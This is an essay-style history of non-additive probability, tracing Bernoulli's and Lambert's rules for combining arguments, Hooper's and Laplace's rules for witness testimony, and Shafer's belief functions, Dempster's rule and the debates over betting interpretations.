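In the case of Gracchus, with the cloak at 1/4 and the pallor again at 1/2, there are eight equally easy combinations. In three of them the pallor proves Gracchus guilty while the cloak proves that another man did it, so we strike those out. Of the other five, two make Gracchus guilty and three make him innocent. The probability of guilt is therefore 2/5, whereas Bernoulli's rule gave 5/8. The pallor still counts against Gracchus, since the cloak alone gave only 1/4, but it no longer guarantees a probability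 of at least 1/2.

Shafer considers the defence that Bernoulli may have meant his rule only for mixed arguments that favour the thing to be proved. This restriction would avoid the absurd result, but the two rules would still disagree. If the mixed argument gave 3/4 for guilt, Bernoulli's rule would yield 7/8 and Lambert's 6/7. Shafer accepts Lambert's criticism and believes that Bernoulli would have accepted it too.

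Lambert's rule also settles Bernoulli's conflict between pure arguments worth 2/3 for a thing and 3/4 for its contrary. Both arguments succeed in 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the cases, which the rule discards because a thing and its contrary can't both be true. Only the first succeeds in 1/6 of the cases, only the second in 1/4, and neither in 1/12. Doubling these shares so that they sum to 1 gives 1/3 for the thing and 1/2 for its contrary, with 1/6 uncommitted. The ratio of the two sides is now 2 to 3, whereas Bernoulli had 8 to 9. Because the rule discards half of all the cases, the answer depends heavily on whether the two arguments are independent.

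Rescaling in this way does not turn weak evidence into strong evidence, because the undetermined cases stay in the total. For arguments worth 1/10 on one side and 1/100 on the other, Lambert's rule gives about 0.099 and 0.009 and leaves 0.892 uncommitted.

### What Dempster's rule adds

Dempster's rule can also combine evidence on different propositions, which Lambert's cannot. If we keep the earlier belief of 0.7 that one of two servants committed a burglary, and separate evidence gives a belief of 0.6 that the burglar was tall, multiplying assigns 0.42 to a tall servant, 0.28 to a servant of any height, and 0.18 to any tall person, and leaves 0.12 uncommitted. If only one of the servants is tall, our belief that he did it is 0.42, although neither piece of evidence pointed to him alone.

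The list of possibilities must be detailed enough for this to work. In his 2016 memoir, Shafer mentions that an insider might have had a stool. If the evidence of height is a mark high on the wall, a short servant standing on a stool could have made it, so the analysis must include that possibility.

Shafer adds that Lambert's syllogism can be treated as a case of Dempster's rule. In the worn coin example, we have a belief of 2/3 that the coin came from the mint, 3/4 that if it came from there it is silver, and 1/4 that if it came from there it is not. Multiplying gives the same 1/2 for silver and 1/6 against, with 1/3 assigned to neither. None of the pairs we multiply is contradictory, so the results don't need rescaling. Dempster's rule therefore covers both of Lambert's methods, the one for the premises of a conclusion and the one for independent arguments.

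### Lambert's readers

Lambert was going against accepted opinion. Abraham de Moivre had written in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1718) that the probabilities of an event happening and failing to happen always add to one. Shafer thinks this was the first statement of that rule. The success of de Moivre's mathematics gave the rule authority, and Bayes, Condorcet and Laplace soon showed how to use additive probabilities for propositions as well. After that, in Shafer's view, Lambert's numbers became unintelligible.

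Pierre Prevost and Simon Lhuilier were the exception. They presented their *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797) to the Berlin academy, where Lambert had held a post from 1765 until his death. They repeated his objection to Bernoulli, credited him as the first to outline the true theory of testimony, and restated his formula in terms of true, false and "insignificant" depositions. An insignificant deposition is what a witness says carelessly about things he hardly knows. They also gave the combined probability that the testimony is insignificant, so they plainly understood that the probabilities of truth and falsehood need not add up to one.

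But they doubted that a judge could know a man well enough to tell his insignificant statements from his false ones, and for most of the memoir they left out the insignificant cases. For two agreeing witnesses, this turns Lambert's rule into an additive one, which they justified by Laplace's method of reasoning from an effect to its causes. For Lambert's own two witnesses, the change raises the probability of their report from 0.88 to about 0.98.

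Prevost and Lhuilier returned briefly to insignificant testimony when they discussed reports that pass from one witness to another, although Shafer describes their memoir as moving from praise of Lambert to the additive case. They argued that a single insignificant link makes the whole report insignificant, and that the probability of the report being insignificant approaches certainty as the chain grows longer. This argument goes beyond Lambert's rule for agreeing witnesses, but later writers did not take it up. Todhunter knew Lambert's objection from their memoir and repeated it in his history of 1865, but he did not give Lambert's general rule or mention that Lambert's probabilities might not add to one.

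Martin, a recent historian, places Lambert in a project to build a logic of the probable that began with Bernoulli, and he reads Lambert's probability as a feature of our knowledge. He calls Lambert's rule of combination a correction and generalization of Bernoulli's and refers readers to Shafer for the details. Martin attributes the correction to Lambert's addition of a third kind of argument, one that proves the contrary in some cases and nothing in the others. That addition made the rule more general, but it did not correct Bernoulli's faulty formula, which involved only pure and mixed arguments. Lambert corrected that formula by striking out the contradictory cases.

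Martin also regards the syllogisms as a traditional form that Lambert's idea of probability did not require. That may be true of the idea in general, but the form mattered for non-additivity. In the basic type of syllogism that Lambert used, learning that C is not A lets us conclude nothing about B, and he had to account for those cases.

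## The unreliable witness, from Hooper and Laplace to Shafer's theory

Lambert's witnesses could tell the truth, lie, or say something that deserves no notice. Seventy-five years earlier, in a 1689 tract against papal infallibility, the English clergyman George Hooper (1640–1727), later Bishop of Bath and Wells, had given two rules for testimony. He combined witnesses of a simpler kind, whose word is either good or worthless. Shafer, in *The Significance of Jacob Bernoulli’s Ars Conjectandi for the Philosophy of Probability* (1996), does not rule out that Hooper influenced Bernoulli, whose notebooks do not show when he found his own rules.

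Hooper repeated the rules anonymously in 1699 in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society. In *Letter 0601*, the clergyman Edmund Gibson sent the paper to Hans Sloane, the society's secretary, and assured him that a good mathematician had approved it. Historians of probability long suspected that the paper was by the Scottish mathematician John Craig, who had calculated how fast belief in Christianity was fading. They learned only in 1981 that Hooper wrote it.

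### What a bad witness is worth

Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, measured a witness's credibility in money. If a man tells you that you have come into £1,200, and you would pay at most a sixth of that to insure against his being wrong, then his report is worth £1,000 to you, five sixths of what certainty would be worth.

If he had the news from someone equally credible, you have only five sixths of five sixths. A report that passes through n people, each with credibility p, therefore has credibility

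pⁿ.

Hooper compared this to discounting money at interest. If each person passes on 100/106 of the certainty he received, about half of it is lost after twelve transmissions, just as a sum due in twelve years is worth about half as much today at 6 per cent.

Witnesses who agree independently strengthen a report. The first leaves a sixth of certainty missing, and the second supplies five sixths of that, which brings the total to 35/36. In general, n agreeing witnesses give

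1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is Bernoulli's rule for pure arguments. Ten witnesses who are each only half credible give 1023/1024. Hooper used the two rules together to argue that old traditions can remain credible. An oral tradition that changes hands every twenty years might lose half its credibility in 240 years, but ten separate traditions that still agree at that point would bring it back to 1023/1024.

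Laplace published different rules for the same two problems in 1814, after Condorcet, Prevost and Lhuilier had given versions of them. In the simplest case there are two possible reports, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Every witness either tells the truth, with probability p, or states the opposite, with probability 1 − p. If n independent witnesses agree, they have all told the truth or all lied, so the probability that their report is true is

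pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

In a chain of two, the final report is true if both witnesses told the truth, and also if both lied, because the second lie reverses the first. That gives p² + (1 − p)², and for n witnesses

1/2 + (2p − 1)ⁿ / 2.

For poor witnesses the results are far apart:

| | Hooper | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agree, p = 0.1 | about 0.65 | about 3 in ten billion |
| Chain of two, p = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
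| Ten agree, p = 0.5 | about 0.999 | 0.5 |

With p = 0.1, Laplace's witness is wrong nine times out of ten. He is useful because we can believe the opposite of what he says, and if ten witnesses like him agree, they are almost certainly wrong. Hooper's witness is trustworthy one time in ten, and the rest of the time his word is no evidence either way. Each rule is right for its own kind of witness. Lambert's formula gives Hooper's rule for agreeing witnesses if nobody ever lies, and Laplace's if no testimony is ever worthless.

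A Bayesian can assume that a bad witness picks one of the two reports at random, rather than always stating the opposite of the truth. If a witness is reliable with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks at random, he is right 55 times in 100, and if ten such witnesses agree, the probability that they are right is about 0.88. A chain of two gives 0.505, which is Hooper's 0.01 plus half of the remaining 0.99. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from different assumptions about bad witnesses, and much less of it comes from additivity. The two approaches still differ, because the Bayesian needs a prior probability to divide up the probability that Hooper's rule leaves uncommitted.

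In 1978 Shafer argued that Hooper's rules make sense only if someone with confidence p in a report has zero confidence that it is false. If a witness with p = 0.1 gave us 0.9 confidence that his report was false, it would be absurd for many such witnesses to make the report nearly certain. This is a good argument about the rules, but Hooper does not seem to have thought this way. He wrote that once twelve transmissions have reduced a report's credibility to a half, it is "an equal Lay, whether the Report be true or no". This is an even bet, so the other half counts against the report. Shafer conceded that the eighteenth-century writers who used such rules did not appear to think of their numbers as non-additive. Hooper's work is therefore good evidence that people found the rules natural, but not that they had the idea of a one-sided probability.

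The rules remained popular for most of the century, and Diderot's *Encyclopédie* adopted them in its article on probability. Jacob Bernoulli's nephew Nicolaus used a similar rule in his 1709 law dissertation. He supposed that each item of evidence against an accused man reduces the credit of his innocence to two thirds of its previous value, so ten items reduce it to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. This is equivalent to Jacob's rule for combining ten pure arguments for guilt, each worth 1/3.

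### How additivity won

Shafer's explanation begins with the delay in publishing Bernoulli's book. Bernoulli had worked out most of his ideas on probability by 1689, but he died in 1705 with the book unfinished, and it appeared only in 1713. His widow and son distrusted the other mathematicians in the family, his brother Johann and Nicolaus, and kept the manuscript from them for years. Other scholars knew the book only from obituaries, which described it as a study of chance in practical affairs. Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who published a treatise on games of chance in 1708, took up this narrower idea and admitted that he could not see how to count cases outside games. When Bernoulli's book came out, Montmort wrote to Nicolaus that it was excellent but had little to teach people who had already thought a lot about the subject.

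In 1718 De Moivre fixed the meaning of "probability" by defining it as the number of chances by which an event may happen, divided by the number by which it may happen or fail. If three chances favour the event and two do not, the probability that it happens is 3/5 and the probability that it fails is 2/5. Every chance counts for or against the event, so the definition does not allow for a case that proves nothing. De Moivre took the word and the scale from 0 to 1 from Bernoulli, but left out the rules for combining arguments. Laplace's additive rules for combining testimony later displaced the older ones.

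Shafer suggested that the theory of arguments might have survived if a mathematician as broad as Lambert had come directly after Bernoulli. But the delay before Lambert can hardly have been decisive. Nicolaus had probably studied the manuscript while working as his uncle's secretary, and most of the examples in his dissertation still make good sense with additive probabilities. Lambert published the fuller theory in 1764, and almost no one read it. Additive probability also had much more to offer. People used it to price annuities and insurance, and Laplace and Gauss used it to help astronomers combine their observations. Outside games, Bernoulli had left no worked example that used real data.

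### Advice from the eighteenth century

At the end of the 1978 paper, Shafer wrote that two ideas had dominated probability for 250 years: that in practical matters it comes from frequencies, and that it must be additive. Both may have been essential to the subject's progress, but he thought further progress might require relying on them less.

Shafer objected to the first idea by repeating that no two cases are alike in every relevant respect. The Victorian logician John Venn had asked which mortality table one should apply to a consumptive Englishman living in Madeira. A table for Englishmen ignores his illness and the climate, and nobody has a table for people exactly like him. Shafer proposed weighing the arguments separately and then combining them, as Bernoulli had. The only scholar since Bernoulli he knew to have attempted something similar was George Boole, who in 1854 proposed treating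 events as independent when nobody had observed how often they occur together.

Shafer appealed to Lambert's syllogisms to argue against the second idea. He also hoped that the two men's example would correct what he considered the modern theory's exaggerated emphasis on decisions at the expense of evidence.

### The witness as a standard of comparison

Critics of Shafer's 1976 book asked what its degrees of belief meant. A Bayesian can interpret a probability of 0.6 as the rate at which a person will take either side of a bet. If the person's rates are not additive, an opponent can make a Dutch book, a combination of bets on which the person loses whatever happens. Peter Williams, who reviewed the book in 1978, also allowed one-sided rates, at which a person offers to bet on a proposition but not against it. To avoid a Dutch book, such rates must be lower probabilities, the smallest values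 found in some set of additive probabilities. No betting scheme appeared to single out belief functions in the same way, and Williams asked why degrees of belief should obey Shafer's conditions.

In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer (1981) replied with an idea he had developed with the psychologist Amos Tversky, that we put a number on evidence by comparing it with a scale of standard examples involving chance. In the Bayesian examples, chance produces the truth itself, as in a throw of a die, while in Shafer's it determines what a message about the truth means.

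If someone draws a code at random from a list, with known chances, and uses it to send us a message, we can decode the message with each code on the list, since we don't know which one he drew. Suppose codes with a total chance of 0.6 turn it into "the bridge is closed", and the others turn it into a message with no content. We then have a belief of 0.6 that the bridge is closed and 0 that it is open. With two independent messages, some pairs of codes would make the messages contradict each other. The senders cannot have used those pairs, which is a reason for the step in Dempster's rule that discards contradictions and rescales the rest.

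Shafer also illustrated the simplest belief functions with an example based on Lambert's syllogism. Suppose we know that every coin from a certain mint is silver, and a device reports that a coin came from that mint. Its report is true with chance 0.6 and otherwise false, as with Laplace's witnesses. The report is still one-sided evidence about silver, because a coin from elsewhere may or may not be silver.

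Shafer came to use Hooper's witnesses for the same purpose. *The combination of evidence* (Shafer, 1986) uses Hooper's rule as the simplest non-Bayesian way to combine evidence, and in his 2016 memoir Shafer names Hooper's "sometimes reliable witnesses" as the obvious scale for evidence that points to a single proposition. *Probability judgement* (Shafer, 2016), his slides for a conference in Munich, gives an example in which Betty and Sally, each reliable with probability 0.9, both report that a limb has fallen on his car. Together their reports justify a belief of 0.99. If they contradict each other, each side gets 9/19 and the remaining 1/19 is uncommitted. A heading in the slides describes this method as older than the Bayesian one, which is true of Hooper's and Bernoulli's rules but doesn't show that the method is better.

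Shafer thought it natural to keep the original chances that the witness is reliable after hearing the message, if the message is our only evidence. A critic can object that an incredible report should make us doubt the witness. Other evidence can reduce our trust when we combine it with the message by Dempster's rule. If a separate source gives us a belief of 0.9 that the bridge is open and no support for its being closed, our belief that it is closed drops from 0.6 to 0.13, which is also the new probability that the witness is reliable.

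### Betting and the rooming house

Shafer denied that the main purpose of a probability judgement is to set betting rates. One can bet at the rates a belief function gives without risking a Dutch book, but in his view this is a minor part of what the numbers mean. Mathematically, every belief function is also a set of lower probabilities, but Shafer used a detective story to show that the two lead to different conclusions when new evidence comes in.

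A detective traces a burglar to a rooming house and has a belief of 0.95 that he is one of the five roomers. Two of them then produce airtight alibis. With belief functions, the 0.95 passes to the other three as a group. If the 0.95 is a lower probability, the detective knows only that the chance that the burglar is a roomer is at least 0.95. That chance might belong entirely to the two men with alibis, so the lower probability for the other three is 0. To avoid this, he can assume that the five were equally likely, which gives the three about 0.92. But the result then depends on the number of roomers. If nineteen out of twenty have alibis, the last man gets about 0.49, whereas the belief function still gives 0.95.

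Shafer saw this dependence on prior assumptions as a weakness of lower probabilities. Others may find it reasonable, because nineteen alibis seem to cast doubt on the trail that led to the house. With belief functions, the alibis do not change the trail's credibility as long as one suspect remains, but a twentieth alibi would reduce the belief that the burglar is a roomer from 0.95 to 0.

Williams also objected to how belief functions treat conditional bets, which the parties call off unless some condition holds. Suppose someone offers the detective a bet that the burglar is a roomer, to be called off if the burglar turns out to be one of the two roomers who later produce alibis. Before the alibis, the belief function supports this bet at no positive rate, because the 0.95 might concern only those two. Afterwards it supports any rate up to 0.95. Bruno de Finetti, the leading advocate of the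 betting interpretation, assumed that the rate for a conditional bet should stay the same when we learn that the condition holds. Shafer agreed when known chances govern the truth, but he did not think that betting itself requires it. Paul Teller had defended the Bayesian rule with a Dutch-book argument in 1973, but Shafer pointed out that Teller assumed additive rates and a list, fixed in advance, of what one might learn.

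When Williams demanded a clear test for whether two bodies of evidence are distinct, Shafer quoted Bernoulli's warning about arguments that look distinct but are really one, and offered no mechanical test. Suppose a homeowner testifies that insecticide drifted onto her property from a neighbouring field, and an inspector finds poisoned bees there. The two items look independent, but she may have invented the story and poisoned the bees herself. Shafer's remedy is to list that possibility explicitly, so that one can judge her honesty and the inspector's competence separately.

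In a footnote to the same article, he wrote that Bernoulli "can be regarded as the founder of the theory of belief functions", because most of Bernoulli's rules are special cases of Dempster's. This is generous, since two of Bernoulli's rules conflict with Dempster's.

### Bernoulli's bridge

By 1996 Shafer was more interested in how Bernoulli had connected mathematics with practical questions. Before Bernoulli, as Shafer tells it, Huygens had a theory of fair prices in games, while lawyers and philosophers had maxims for weighing the arguments they called probabilities. Bernoulli connected the two through three ideas. The law of large numbers lets us learn from experience how easily things happen, which we already know in games. The rules for combining arguments put the traditional maxims into numbers. The definition of probability as a part of certainty is central to this connection, because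 an argument is worth a share of certainty just as a player's position is worth a share of the stakes.

Bernoulli accepted that this bridge might fail in a given case, because observations were lacking or the arguments were too entangled. After de Moivre, Shafer argued, mathematicians stopped building it and treated practical problems as examples of their theory. He found the same habit in both modern schools. Frequentists, who define probability as long-run frequency, demand a randomness that few real problems have, and they cannot explain why their methods often work without it. Bayesians accept any problem but, on his account, cannot tell a good application from a bad one. His charge against Bayesians is too harsh, since they do check their models against new data.

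Shafer proposed to "give back to practical problems their own logic". The mathematical theory would again be a theory of games, and people would connect it to real questions in whatever way suited the case, with belief functions as only one option. He described both Bayesian and belief-function arguments as analogies to the structure of practical arguments, a more modest claim than he had made for Bernoulli's ideas in 1978.

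In the early 1980s Shafer had raised money to translate all of *Ars Conjectandi* into English and recruited Edith Sylla, a historian who knew late medieval Latin. In 1996 he still expected to finish the translation with her and Anthony Edwards, and hoped that Bernoulli's influence might soon rival that of Laplace and Bayes. Sylla completed it without him, and it came out in 2006. Ten years later Shafer called it a very important contribution but regretted that it had not "dented the established tradition" of praising Bernoulli's theorem and ignoring his broader idea of probability. He listed among the neglected points Bernoulli's "insistence" that probability judgements cannot always be additive, though "insistence" is too strong a word, since Bernoulli never argued the point.

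Shafer (2021) returned to the subject in *Comment*, a reply to Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng, who had used upper and lower probabilities to explain some old paradoxes. He sided with those who deny that every event has a numerical probability. Besides Bernoulli, he cited the French mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, who in 1767 distinguished games, where we can count cases, from matters like insurance, where we learn the numbers from experience, and from subjects like medicine, law and history, where mathematical demonstration is rare or impossible. Bernoulli, however, wanted to supply numbers in law, where d'Alembert doubted they belong at all. Shafer had also become friendlier to upper and lower probabilities and was tempted to see their growing popularity as a return to d'Alembert's common sense.

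Shafer mainly criticized the belief that we can always revise our probabilities by a fixed rule. He thought Bayes's rule for taking in new information is justified only if we had a plan beforehand of what we might learn at each stage. Three yes-or-no observations have eight possible sequences of results, from which one could define 256 events, but there are only seven possible points at which something is still left to observe. We could never learn most of the 256 events on their own. Outside such a plan, he concluded, we also need ways to evaluate and combine evidence that nobody anticipated, such as those Bernoulli proposed in his chapter on arguments.
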